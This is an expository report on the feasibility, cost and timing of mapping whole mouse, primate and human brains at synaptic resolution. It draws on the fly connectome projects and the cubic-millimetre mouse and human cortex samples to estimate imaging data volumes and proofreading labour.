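# Mapping every connection in mouse, primate and human brains: feasibility, cost and timing

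## What a connectome is, and how large the task is

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, the contacts through which they signal to one another. The first, of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, was published in 1986 after years of tracing by hand. Maps of the whole fruit fly brain followed in the 2020s. As of September 2025, the largest published mammalian samples measured about one cubic millimetre, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). That is about 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain and less than a millionth of a human one.

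Several groups now want to map an entire mouse brain, and some also want to map monkey and human brains. In *The Mind of a Mouse* (2020), the neuroscientists Abbott, Bock and colleagues jointly call for a mouse project. They expect it to provide a full census of cell types, a way to study how experience alters wiring, and a view of psychiatric disorders that ordinary pathology has failed to explain. Other researchers want to build working computer models of brains, and some hope these will lead to AI systems that are easier to align with human values. Timing matters for that last purpose, because a map completed after AI can do most human intellectual work may come too late to influence the AI's design.

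### Neurons, axons, dendrites and synapses

A typical neuron has a cell body and two sets of branches. The dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and the axon carries the neuron's own signal away. Some human axons run all the way from the motor cortex to the lower spine. Where an axon meets another neuron, usually on a dendrite, the two may form a synapse.

Most synapses are chemical. The axon's side stores a signalling substance, the neurotransmitter, in small spheres called vesicles and releases it across a narrow cleft. *Automated Detection of Synapses in Serial Section Transmission Electron Microscopy Image Stacks* reports that the vesicles are 40 to 50 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) across and the cleft is 10 to 20 nm wide. The membranes on both sides of the cleft are thicker than elsewhere, which helps people and software recognise synapses in images. Some neurons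 also exchange current directly through gap junctions, which are only about 2 nm wide. Existing maps often miss them.

A dense tangle of axons and dendrites, called the neuropil, fills almost all the space between cell bodies. A thin axon therefore touches other cells along most of its length, and tracing it requires distinguishing its membrane from theirs at every point. The finished connectome is a mathematical graph, with neurons as nodes and synapses as edges.

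### Three kinds of map

Researchers use the word "connectome" for maps at three different scales. The coarsest maps come from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Water diffuses more easily along a bundle of axons than across it. A scanner can measure this difference, and software uses it to infer the paths of the large fibre tracts. The method works in living people, so it is widely used. But its maps have a resolution of roughly a millimetre, and a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains about 120,000 neurons, so they can't show individual neurons. Abbott and colleagues propose scanning a mouse this way before cutting up its brain, to learn which features of the wiring produce the signals that hospital scanners record.

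A mesoscale map shows which regions, or which labelled cells, send axons where. The standard example is the mouse atlas published in 2014 by the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle. Peixoto, who maintains a public catalogue of network data, describes how the institute made it. In each of 469 experiments, the researchers injected a virus into one spot in the right half of a mouse's brain. Neurons at that spot then produced a green fluorescent protein, which spread along their axons. The researchers imaged the whole brain, fitted the images to a common atlas of 295 regions per hemisphere, and measured how much of each region glowed. Because one injection often covered parts of several regions, they also fitted a linear model that treats each experiment's signal as a sum of contributions from the injected regions. The model covers 213 regions and gives a non-zero connection strength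 for 16,954 of the about 45,000 possible pairs within the same hemisphere.

Such an atlas combines data from many animals and describes connections by region. An axon that enters a region may form synapses with some types of neuron there and avoid others, as Abbott and colleagues point out, and it matters greatly to a circuit whether the axon excites the region's excitatory cells or its inhibitory ones. Ordinary light microscopes cannot show which cells the axon forms synapses with. At best they separate points 200 to 300 nm apart sideways and about 1,000 nm apart in depth, according to *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*. Many axons lie close to a dendrite without forming a synapse with it, so closeness does not prove a connection. The methods review *Advanced Technologies for Local Neural Circuits in the Cerebral Cortex* holds that only electron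 microscopy (EM), which forms images with electrons instead of light, shows the thickened membranes of a synapse clearly enough to prove a contact.

Maps at synaptic resolution meet that standard. They contain every neuron and every chemical synapse in the tissue of one individual. Below, "connectome" means a map of this kind.

### Why the voxels must be so small

A volume image consists of voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the thinnest axons are about 50 nm across and that following them requires voxels of 10 to 20 nm. Such an axon is five voxels wide at 10 nm and two and a half at 20 nm, including its membrane. At 50 nm, it blurs into its neighbours.

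Estimates of the thinnest axons vary. The paper on synapse detection gives 100 nm for cortical axons, and there is a physical reason to expect few much thinner than that. *Micro-CT and deep learning*, a review of insect imaging, explains that ion channels in the membrane open at random, and that in axons under 100 nm the resulting electrical noise grows so steeply that it obscures the signal. Many synapses sit on spines, small knobs joined to a dendrite by a neck that can also be very thin. *Estimating neuronal connectivity from axonal and dendritic density fields* cites minimum widths below about 50 nm for both axons and spine necks, and concludes that imaging must resolve details smaller than about 30 nm.

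In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) assume for planning purposes that tracing can succeed with cubic voxels under 18 nm on a side, or with flat ones under 13 by 13 by 46 nm. The flat shape suits electron microscopy of thin slices, which gives much finer detail within a slice than from one slice to the next. They add that tracing also depends on good staining, strong contrast and undamaged tissue.

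Doubling the edge of a voxel would cut the data to an eighth, but the software would lose track of more axons, and each axon can carry thousands of synapses. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains 523 million detected synapses, or about 4,400 for each of its neurons. (The average is rough because many of the axons belong to cells outside the sample.) The human neocortex has an estimated 164 trillion synapses and 16 billion neurons, or about 10,000 synapses per neuron. If the software loses an axon close to the cell body, an error called a split, nearly all of that neuron's outgoing synapses can no longer be traced to it. In a merge, the software joins the axon to a neighbouring cell and assigns thousands of synapses to the wrong neuron. A merge is usually more harmful, because it adds false connections to the map, while a split leaves a loose end that someone can find.

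Even small error rates also become a problem when tracing long axons. An axon that runs straight through a centimetre of tissue crosses 250,000 slices, each 40 nm thick. If the chance of losing track of it at each slice were only one in a million, about 22 per cent of such axons would still be lost at some point.

### From tissue to map

Mapping at synaptic resolution destroys the brain, so any recording of its activity has to come first. After death, chemical fixatives preserve the tissue's structure. For electron microscopy, technicians then soak the tissue in heavy metals such as osmium, which make the membranes visible. The metals must stain the centre of the block as evenly as its surface. In 2020 Abbott and colleagues listed uniform staining of nearly a cubic centimetre as one of the unsolved problems of a mouse project. In 2024 Collins and colleagues cited improved protocols that penetrate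 a whole mouse brain.

The alternative is to enlarge the tissue. In expansion microscopy, researchers infuse it with a gel that swells and pulls its contents apart evenly. Sixteenfold swelling in each dimension lets a light microscope that normally resolves about 300 nm resolve roughly 20 nm in the original tissue. Researchers can then use fluorescent labels to mark particular proteins, while electron microscopy reveals very little about them. The labels can also reveal protein barcodes, which are random combinations of marker proteins made by genetically modified neurons. These barcodes help researchers match scattered fragments of the same cell.

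For electron microscopy, a diamond knife then cuts the tissue into slices 30 to 40 nm thick. A mouse brain yields hundreds of thousands of them, and a lost or folded slice interrupts every neuron that passes through it. Some instruments avoid loose slices by imaging the face of the block and then removing a thin layer with a knife or an ion beam. Expanded tissue also needs cutting, though into much thicker pieces. Collins and colleagues calculate that a human brain at 24-fold expansion could be more than 3.5 metres long.

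The mouse cortex samples in *Nanometer-scale views of visual cortex reveal anatomical features of primary cilia* were imaged at typical settings, with 4 nm resolution within each slice and slices 40 nm thick. Software stitches together the many pictures of each slice and aligns the slice with the ones above and below, correcting for folds and stretching. Mistakes here cause later errors, since an axon that jumps sideways between two badly aligned slices looks as if it ends.

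The next step is segmentation, in which a neural network assigns every voxel to a cell, separating the images into individual neurons. Other software finds the synapses and identifies the two cells each one joins. The last step is proofreading, in which people, increasingly helped by other programs, look for and repair splits and merges. Collins and colleagues judged in 2024 that processing the images was a larger bottleneck than taking them, because no fully automatic method traced neurons accurately enough.

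### How large the brains are

Most of the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues. The volumes for the two monkeys follow from that group's estimates of the amount of data for each brain. The monkeys' neuron counts come originally from work that Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues published in 2007.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | 0.002 (whole body) |
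| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Fruit fly, adult | 130,000–140,000 | 0.04 (0.0175 in Collins and colleagues) |
| Mouse | 63–70 million | 420–460 (often rounded to 500) |
| Marmoset | about 640 million | about 5,800 |
| Macaque | about 6.4 billion | about 104,000 |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1,000,000–1,400,000 |

Planners discuss the step from fly to mouse most, but they differ widely on how large it is. Collins and colleagues take the fly brain as 0.0175 cubic millimetres and the mouse brain as 500, which makes the mouse's 28,571 times larger. With the fly volume that Zanichelli and colleagues use, the factor is 12,500. A ratio of 6,500 is also in use, which implies a fly brain of nearly 0.08 cubic millimetres. The disagreement is almost entirely about the size of the fly brain, which is so small that the result may depend on whether one includes the optic lobes and on how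 much the tissue shrank in preparation. Adding the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, brings the male's central nervous system to 0.054 cubic millimetres.

A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain, a far smaller increase than the one in volume. Brain volume per neuron is roughly 300 cubic micrometres in the fly, 6,400 in the mouse and 14,000 in the human. Longer and more branched wiring takes up much of the extra space, and support cells and blood vessels take up some of it. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has nearly as many neurons as a whole fly brain, spread through 25 times the volume. Each mouse neuron will therefore take more work to map than experience with flies suggests.

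Neuron counts can also mislead because neurons are packed more densely in some regions than in others. About 52 million of the mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and only 8.6 million are in the neocortex. The human cerebellum has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons but only a tenth of the brain's volume. Volume is the better guide to the cost of cutting, imaging and storage. The amount of proofreading depends more on how many neurons there are, how far they extend and how often the software makes mistakes.

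### How much data a whole brain produces

A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁸ cubic nanometres, so a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10²⁰. A voxel 10 nm on a side takes up 1,000 cubic nanometres, so the whole brain comes to 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. At two bytes each, that is 10¹⁸ bytes, or one exabyte, the same as the million terabytes that Abbott and colleagues expect.

For a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres, the same calculation gives 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels and 2.4 × 10²¹ bytes, or 2.4 zettabytes. A marmoset brain would produce 11.6 exabytes and a macaque brain 208 exabytes.

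Real data support the order of magnitude of these estimates. The published cubic millimetre of human cortex produced 1.4 petabytes of data (a petabyte is a thousandth of an exabyte), which scales to about 0.7 exabytes for a mouse brain and 1.6 zettabytes for a human one. By assuming 18 nm voxels and one byte per voxel, Collins and colleagues arrive at only 85.7 petabytes for the mouse and 205.7 exabytes for the human, about a twelfth of the original estimates. Compression could reduce the stored amount further, but the microscopes must still record every voxel once. At a billion 10 nm voxels per second, a single instrument running without pause would take about 16 years to image a mouse brain and 38,000 years to image a human one.

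## Complete maps of small nervous systems

Every finished map covers less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre of tissue. The animals mapped so far are worms, fruit flies and a few simpler creatures, such as the larva of the sea squirt. For anyone planning to map a mouse brain, these projects are mainly useful as a record of how many hours people spent on each neuron and which changes in method reduced that number.

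### Tracing by hand

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and roughly 10,000 synapses. John White and colleagues made the 1986 map by tracing them by eye through stacks of electron micrographs, which is usually said to have taken about 15 years. Their map combines several worms, as Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) note in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, which presents the first map of a whole adult fly brain. Combining worms was possible because they all have almost exactly the same neurons.

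The fly larva has about 3,000 neurons and half a million synapses. Work on mapping them began in 2012 and involved more than 50 researchers in over 15 laboratories, according to *Learning from connectomics on the fly*, a 2017 review by Schlegel, Costa and Jefferis. They credit much of the project's success to the way the laboratories divided the work. Each traced the circuits it was already studying, such as those for smell or movement, within a shared set of images. The map of the larva's brain appeared in 2023.

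The same approach was too slow to map an adult fly's brain. Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues (2018) published images of an entire female brain in *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*, after about 16 months at the microscope. Schlegel's group had already begun tracing neurons in these images. In four person-years, they traced about 0.7 metres of axons, dendrites and their branches, or roughly 0.1 millimetres an hour. They expected the whole brain to contain about 100 metres and to take 500 to 5,000 person-years to trace.

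Dorkenwald and colleagues later measured about 149 metres of cable in 139,255 neurons. At 0.1 millimetres an hour, tracing this cable would have taken about 745 person-years, or 10.7 hours per neuron, which is close to the 11.2 hours per neuron sometimes quoted for the first tracing in these images.

### Letting software trace first

In 2020 a team at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia published the hemibrain, a map of a large part of the fly's central brain. It contains more than 25,000 neurons and 20 million synapses (Pipkin, 2020, in the commentary *Mapping the mind of a fly*). About 20,000 of the neurons lie mostly inside the imaged volume, but large parts of the others lie outside it.

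Here software traced the neurons and people corrected its errors. The segmentation program, a flood-filling network, starts at a point inside a neuron and repeatedly identifies neighbouring voxels that belong to the same cell. At the time, such programs needed images that were equally sharp in all directions, so the team used ion-beam microscopy, which gave cubic voxels of 8 nm but was slower and more expensive than imaging loose slices. It also required cutting the sample into slabs 20 micrometres thick, imaging them one by one and joining the images.

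Proofreading the hemibrain took about 50 person-years, or four to five hours per neuron. An upper figure of 100 person-years is also cited, which would double the time per neuron. Even then, the gain over hand tracing is larger than it looks, because neurons of the central brain average 2.1 millimetres of cable, twice the average for the whole brain, and tracing one by hand would have taken about 21 hours.

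### Sharing out the corrections

FlyWire, the project behind the 2024 map, reused the whole-brain images from 2018. These show loose slices 40 nm thick, which earlier software had struggled to align. A neural network trained to predict how far each slice had shifted largely solved that problem. A second network then marked the boundaries between cells. This approach is older than flood-filling and takes less computation.

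FlyWire opened to fly researchers in 2019. Its software stores each neuron as a set of small fragments joined by links, so a proofreader can add a link to rejoin a neuron that was split, or remove one to separate neurons that were wrongly merged. Everyone then works on the corrected version. More than 50 laboratories joined, and they began by repairing the neurons they wanted to study. Volunteers from Eyewire, an online game in which players trace neurons, also contributed.

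Paid teams did most of the remaining work. Each professional proofreader practised on more than 200 cells before working on the real data. The teams started with every piece of the central brain that contained a cell nucleus, then took the remaining pieces in descending order of synapse count, stopping at 100. Finally, they checked smaller pieces that had at least one strong connection.

The project recorded 3,013,513 edits, about 22 per neuron. From a sample of timed tasks, Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate an average of 79 seconds per edit, which totals 33.1 person-years, or 28.5 minutes per neuron. A figure of 19 minutes per neuron has also been reported, but it is inconsistent with this estimate because it would total only 22 person-years.

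The fall from more than four hours to less than half an hour is partly because FlyWire includes both optic lobes, which process vision and contain tens of thousands of short neurons. Labour per millimetre of cable is a fairer measure. It fell from about ten hours for tracing by hand to roughly two for the hemibrain and 27 minutes for FlyWire, a reduction of about four- or fivefold at each step.

### The newer fly maps and the zebrafish

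Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fly in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. Like the hemibrain team, they used ion-beam microscopes, running seven for 13 months. At the same speed and resolution, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 46,000 microscope-years to image.

Software also took over some of the corrections. *Autoproof* (2025) describes a program that examined a million loose fragments from the male fly and proposed about 200,000 attachments to larger neurons. The attachments were accurate enough to enter the final map without human review, but they raised the completeness of its connections by only 1.3 percentage points.

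A map of a second female fly, called BANC ("brain and nerve cord"), followed in June 2026. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) report that 155 people proofread 155,916 of about 160,000 expected neurons over about three and a half years. They proofread some of these only roughly. The map lacks the lamina, the outermost layer of the visual system, and remains open to further annotation.

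| Map | Neurons | Proofreading (person-years) | Time per neuron | Synapses with both neurons identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain, 2020 | 20,000–25,000 | 50 | 4–5 hours | not compared here |
| FlyWire, 2024 | 139,255 | 33.1 | 28.5 minutes | about 42% |
| Male fly, 2025 | 166,691 | 44 | 32 minutes | 40% |
| BANC, 2026 | 155,916 | 38.6 | 30 minutes | 18% |

The times per neuron are calculated from the published totals, assuming 2,000 hours per person-year. They have stayed near half an hour across the last three maps, but the projects overlapped, so the table does not show that progress has stopped.

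The larval zebrafish will probably be the first vertebrate with a complete brain map. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by September 2025, researchers had imaged several larval brains at synaptic resolution, finished the automatic segmentation and begun proofreading. A larval zebrafish's brain is close in size to a fly's, so a finished map would test the methods on vertebrate tissue, but not at a much larger scale.

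### How complete the maps are

As the last column of the table shows, a map described as complete can still lack many connections. FlyWire's proofreaders concentrated on each neuron's backbone, its thick main branches. Fine side branches, or twigs, often remain detached, and most of the places where a fly neuron receives signals are on twigs. FlyWire assigns 94 per cent of the sending sides of synapses to a proofread neuron, but only 45 per cent of the receiving sides. Raising the receiving share to 50 per cent would mean checking more than 700,000 further fragments. Dorkenwald and colleagues conclude that substantial improvement will have to come from better images and software.

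The maps are still useful because connected fly neurons often share many synapses. If two neurons share ten synapses, and each synapse has an independent 45 per cent chance of appearing in the map, the chance of missing all ten is about 0.3 per cent. With BANC's 23 per cent for receiving sides, it rises to about 7 per cent. A connection made by a single synapse would be missing more often than not in both maps. To avoid false connections, Dorkenwald and colleagues count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five detected synapses, which also removes many weak but real connections. Unlike the worm map, none of the three recent fly maps includes gap junctions.

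There is good evidence that FlyWire is accurate for neurons' backbones and strong connections. When expert proofreaders rechecked 826 random FlyWire neurons, the earlier versions scored 99.2 per cent by volume on a measure that penalises both missing and wrongly added pieces. FlyWire and the hemibrain also largely agree on strong connections where they overlap, although they come from different flies and different kinds of microscope. Other groups have built simulations using the FlyWire map.

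### From fly to mouse

The simplest way to forecast proofreading time for a mouse brain is to multiply the time per fly neuron by the number of mouse neurons. At 19 minutes each, 70 million neurons would take 22 million hours, or about 11,000 person-years. FlyWire's published total implies 28.5 minutes per neuron, which would raise the estimate to about 16,600 person-years. A staff of 1,000 proofreaders could finish in 11 to 17 years.

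Both figures are far too low, because a mouse neuron's wiring is much longer and more branched. Schlegel and colleagues put the cable in mouse cortex at about 4.6 kilometres per cubic millimetre. That volume holds roughly 120,000 neurons, so the average is about 38 millimetres per neuron, compared with just over one millimetre in the fly. Only about one in a thousand of the neurons that lie entirely within the fly's brain has more than 19 millimetres, half the mouse average.

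If the whole mouse brain had as much neuronal cable per cubic millimetre as the cortex, it would contain about 2,300 kilometres, or about 15,000 times as much as the fly brain. Scaling FlyWire's labour by cable length would then give roughly 510,000 person-years of work, compared with about 11 million for tracing by hand.

Fly brain tissue is denser than mammalian cortex, so tissue density does not explain the difference. The fly brain has about 8.5 kilometres of cable per cubic millimetre and 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre, compared with less than one synapse per cubic micrometre in mammalian cortex.

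The estimate of 510,000 person-years assumes that people would have to make as many corrections per millimetre as they did in the fly, about 20. Different tissue, better images or better software could change that number considerably, by an amount that cannot be estimated from the fly maps.

### What a brain in many blocks would add

A fly's brain is small enough to prepare and cut as a single sample. The entire nervous system imaged for BANC made 7,010 slices, a stack about 0.3 millimetres high. Fixatives and heavy metals travel only a fraction of a millimetre to reach the centre. A mouse brain is more than a centimetre long, and plans for mapping it generally divide it into slabs or blocks so that many microscopes can work at once.

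The hemibrain provides the closest test of such a division, since its slabs had to be rejoined after imaging. But those slabs were less than a millimetre across, and its neurons crossed relatively few cuts. In a mouse brain cut into slabs of the same thickness, an axon running straight through a centimetre of tissue would cross 500 cuts. To lose no more than 5 per cent of such axons, the software would have to mismatch no more than about one in 10,000 at each cut. Thicker slabs would reduce the number of cuts, but not every microscope can image them.

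Damage is also easier to tolerate in flies, because most fly neurons have a recognisable counterpart on the other side of the brain and in other flies. In the FlyWire brain, the left lamina had partly torn away from the region behind it, which made some of its neurons harder to reconstruct, but the right side was intact. Bates and colleagues used similarities between counterparts to match nearly 148,000 BANC neurons to known cell types. Neurons in the mouse cortex generally have no such individual counterparts, so if a cut destroys the path of an axon, researchers cannot use another part of the brain or another mouse to find out where that axon went.

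## Mapped samples of mouse and human cortex

No electron microscopy dataset contains a complete area of a mammal's brain, as Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) note in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. The two largest samples, each about a cubic millimetre, come from the visual cortex of a mouse and the temporal lobe of a woman with epilepsy. Of the other rodent samples published with public reconstructions in the preceding ten years, only three were at least a twentieth as large as the mouse sample.

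### Recording and cutting one mouse's visual cortex

In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick said it was useless to ask for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. In 2016 the US government began a $100 million programme, Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), to obtain roughly these data from a mouse, as Zimmer (2025) reported in the *New York Times*. FlyWire later used the segmentation and proofreading tools developed for MICrONS.

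The team operated on 31 mice and chose one male for mapping. Its excitatory neurons produced a protein that glows when calcium enters a firing cell. In March 2018, researchers at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston recorded the activity of about 75,900 of these neurons through a glass window in the mouse's skull. The mouse stood on a treadmill while it watched film clips, sports videos and artificial patterns on a screen. The recordings cover parts of the primary visual cortex and three neighbouring visual areas.

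After the mouse's death, researchers at the Allen Institute stained the tissue and cut it into 27,972 slices about 40 nm thick. Cutting took 12 days, and people watched in shifts around the clock so they could stop the machine if it was about to lose several slices in a row. They had to retrim the block and change the knife partway through, which divided the sample into two parts. Five automated microscopes then took about six months to image 26,652 of the slices.

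The team built the map from a run of about 20,000 slices in which it had lost about one in a thousand and never two in a row. A group at Princeton University aligned and segmented the images. Large folds in the slices caused most of the segmentation errors, even though the software could correct much of the distortion around them. The reconstructed block measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres in the living animal, a volume of 0.93 cubic millimetres.

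The raw images totaled 2 petabytes. The Allen Institute's *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain* (2025) gives a figure of 1.6 petabytes, perhaps because the team reconstructed only three-quarters of the slices it had imaged. More than 150 researchers worked on the project over seven years.

Software detected 523 million synapses. Bae and colleagues compared its results with 8,611 synapses that people had marked by hand. About 96 per cent of its detections were real, and it found 89 per cent of the actual synapses. These rates imply a true total of about 565 million.

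### Why the neuron counts differ

MICrONS Explorer, the project's data site, estimates that the whole block contains 200,000 cells, of which 120,000 are neurons. The others are mostly glia, the brain's support cells, and blood vessel cells. Some press reports mistook the total cell count for the number of neurons, including one in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, which reported more than 200,000 neurons in the sample.

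CBS News reported a third figure, 84,000 neurons, which covers only the larger of the two parts, containing 65 per cent of the slices. Software and proofreaders had separated 84,035 neurons from one another in that part. At the same density, the whole block would contain about 129,000 neurons, reasonably close to the estimate of 120,000.

### How much of the mouse map is reliable

The software traced dendrites much better than axons. When it assigned an incoming synapse to a particular neuron, it was right about 99 per cent of the time. Axons, especially those of excitatory neurons, are thinner, and the software broke them into pieces more often.

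By September 2024 people and software had made 1,046,656 corrections, all in the larger part, about a third as many as FlyWire needed for an entire fly brain. Only 1,433 neurons, or 1.7 per cent of those in the larger part, had proofread axons, and many of those axons were still incomplete. The outputs of proofread neurons include just over 900,000 synaptic connections to other neurons, about 0.3 per cent of the 337 million synapses detected in that part. The smaller part has had no proofreading, according to MICrONS Explorer.

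A full-time proofreader extending axons makes 400 to 600 corrections in a working week, or one every four to six minutes. In FlyWire, a correction took 79 seconds on average. Since a mouse axon needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, finishing one takes roughly 7 to 100 hours. The estimate of 510,000 person-years for a whole mouse brain, scaled up from the fly by cable length, comes to about 15 hours per neuron, which is towards the low end of this range. The true time per neuron could be higher with the same software, because the proofreaders followed each axon only to the edge of the sample.

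Once an axon has been proofread, however, 60 to 95 per cent of its outgoing synapses lead to an identified cell, depending on the neuron. Bae and colleagues give the example of a neuron in the upper layers of the cortex with 1,412 outgoing synapses. Of these, 1,053 lead to a cell whose body is in the sample, and 359 lead to loose fragments such as detached spines. FlyWire has the opposite weakness, with gaps mostly on the receiving side.

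Researchers could not have used recordings from another animal, because even mouse neurons of the same type respond to different things. The team therefore had to find each recorded cell again in the electron microscope images, using landmarks such as blood vessels. Experts matched 15,439 neurons by hand. Two automatic methods gave the same match for 29,620 neurons, and these matches agreed with the experts' 89 per cent of the time. One early finding is that excitatory neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, both within a visual area and between areas.

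### A thin slab of human cortex

Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024) describe the human sample, known as H01, in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*. Surgeons removed the tissue from the left temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epileptic seizures in the hippocampus below. Such operations are one of the few sources of human brain tissue fresh enough to preserve well. The sample looked normal under a light microscope, but the team cannot rule out subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or the drugs used to treat it.

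The researchers wanted to include all six layers of the cortex, which is about 3 millimetres thick in humans. The speed of their microscope limited the volume they could image, so they made the sample wide and thin. They cut 5,019 slices, each about 34 nanometres thick on average, which make a stack 0.17 millimetres high. They imaged the slices with a microscope that scans with 61 electron beams at once. A flood-filling network, the type of program used for the hemibrain, then traced the cells.

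| | Mouse sample (MICrONS) | Human sample (H01) |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions (mm) | 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 | about 3 × 2 × 0.17 |
| Volume (mm³) | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| Image data (petabytes) | 1.6–2 | 1.4 |
| Neurons | about 120,000 | 16,087 |
| Synapses detected | 523 million | 150 million |
| Synapses per neuron | about 4,400 | about 9,300 |
| Neurons proofread | 1,433 (axons, to varying degrees) | 104 |

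The human sample has far fewer neurons than the mouse sample because neurons are much more widely spaced in human cortex. Glia outnumber neurons in the human sample two to one. Its synapse count is less certain than the mouse count because, in a test, the software missed 35 per cent of inhibitory synapses and 11 per cent of excitatory ones.

By volume, H01 is 0.00009 per cent of a human brain, or slightly less than a millionth (1.05 cubic millimetres out of about 1.2 million). Its share of the neurons is only 0.00002 per cent (16,087 out of 86 billion), because most human neurons are packed into the cerebellum. Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* gives a minimum of 100 trillion synapses for the whole brain, so H01's share of synapses could be as high as 0.00015 per cent. Published percentages differ widely because they use different measures. Volume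 is the most useful one for comparing the work of cutting and imaging.

The 104 proofread neurons are 0.6 per cent of those in the sample. The team produced two versions of the segmentation, one of which joined fragments more readily, leaving fewer splits but more merges. Each neuron needed 238 split corrections and 400 merge corrections in that version, compared with 504 and 257 in the more conservative one. The team chose the conservative version for public proofreading, although it requires more corrections overall, 761 per neuron. At that rate the whole sample would need about 12 million corrections. If each took four to six minutes, as in the mouse, the work would take 400 to 600 person-years.

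### Why missing synapses matter more in cortex

Repeated synapses make up for many of the gaps in fly maps, but H01 provides evidence that they would help much less in human cortex. In its automatic segmentation, 96.5 per cent of the connections between an axon and a target cell have only one synapse. This figure is too high because some axons are broken into pieces, and each piece counts as a separate input. But when the team proofread one excitatory neuron's axon and its 397 targets, 72 per cent of the targets still received only one synapse, and 97.5 per cent received four or fewer.

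FlyWire's rule of ignoring connections with fewer than five synapses would remove almost all of that neuron's outputs. Mapping cortex therefore requires more complete tracing than mapping the fly brain, and it cannot use repeated synapses to filter out false connections.

Some connections are much stronger. The same axon made 53 synapses with one inhibitory neuron. Among the 2,743 neurons with at least 3,000 incoming synapses in the sample, 39 per cent had at least one input of seven or more synapses. An incomplete map could still show these strong connections, but it would miss most of the weak ones, which make up the bulk of the wiring.

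### Axons that leave the sample

Better tracing cannot recover the parts of neurons that lie outside the tissue. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* reports that the mouse block is large enough to contain all the dendrites of a typical cortical neuron. The block also contains much of the local axon of a neuron near its centre. However, many cortical axons continue to other regions, and axons from those regions enter the block. These axons are cut off at the block's surface, so an incoming axon appears as a fragment without a cell body.

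The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how many inputs this affects. In the larger part of the mouse sample, 94 proofread excitatory axons made 69,962 synapses, an average of 744 each. Proofread inhibitory axons averaged 2,754. Typically, 10 to 15 per cent of neurons in mouse cortex are inhibitory. If these averages held for all 84,035 neurons, they would make 79 to 88 million of the 337 million synapses found there. The remaining three-quarters or so would come from neurons with cell bodies elsewhere. The estimate could be too high or too low, because some of the proofread axons are incomplete, while others belong to neurons near the centre of the sample, which have more of their axon inside it than usual.

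Even a perfectly traced cubic millimetre would therefore show where most of its inputs arrive but not which neurons sent them. Signals from the eyes, for example, reach the visual cortex through the thalamus, which lies deep in the brain and entirely outside the sample. Other inputs come from even farther away. In October 2026 the Allen Institute's *out of the blue* reported the longest neuron yet measured in a mouse, which belongs to the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem whose axons spread through much of the brain.

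H01 has the same problem, and because the slab is only 0.17 millimetres thick, it cuts through many dendrites as well as axons. Bae and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which the sample includes every cortical layer, but its neurons are less complete and it is less suited to studying local circuits.

Enlarging a block only slowly increases the distance an axon can run before it reaches an edge. A cube of 10 cubic millimetres is 2.15 millimetres on a side, so it roughly doubles the distance available in a cube of 1 cubic millimetre. An irregular block cut to follow a known circuit can keep more connections intact than a cube of the same volume.

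### The next step: ten cubic millimetres

Two projects, both with money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), aim to map blocks of this kind in the mouse. In one, Harvard, Princeton and Google are working on the hippocampal formation, which is important for memory. According to NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), they plan to image 10 cubic millimetres by electron microscopy of loose slices and to develop a process that could later handle a whole mouse brain, which is 50 times larger. The images may exceed tens of petabytes. Google Research contributes computing and analysis but receives none of the NIH funding.

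The Allen Institute leads the other project, and its *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* (2023) describes a plan to image up to 10 cubic millimetres containing a loop through three parts of the brain. The cortex sends signals to the basal ganglia, a group of structures involved in choosing actions. The basal ganglia signal to the thalamus, which signals back to the cortex. A block that follows the loop would include both ends of many long axons that a sample of cortex alone would cut off. Forrest Collman, one of the researchers, attributes the choice to growing evidence that most of the brain's computations take place in networks spread across many regions.

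The Allen team will use transmission electron microscopes, the type used for MICrONS. It also plans to image an entire hemisphere at a resolution of 120 nm. That is too coarse to follow the thinnest axons, so the images cannot yield a connectome, but producing them would test how well the team can handle much larger pieces of tissue. The team will then assess whether the same technology could image a whole mouse brain.

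| Project | Target | Method | Public results by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, Princeton and Google | Hippocampal formation, 10 mm³ | Electron microscopy of loose slices | No images or segmentation known |
| Allen Institute | Loop of cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus, up to 10 mm³ | Transmission electron microscopy | No images or segmentation known |

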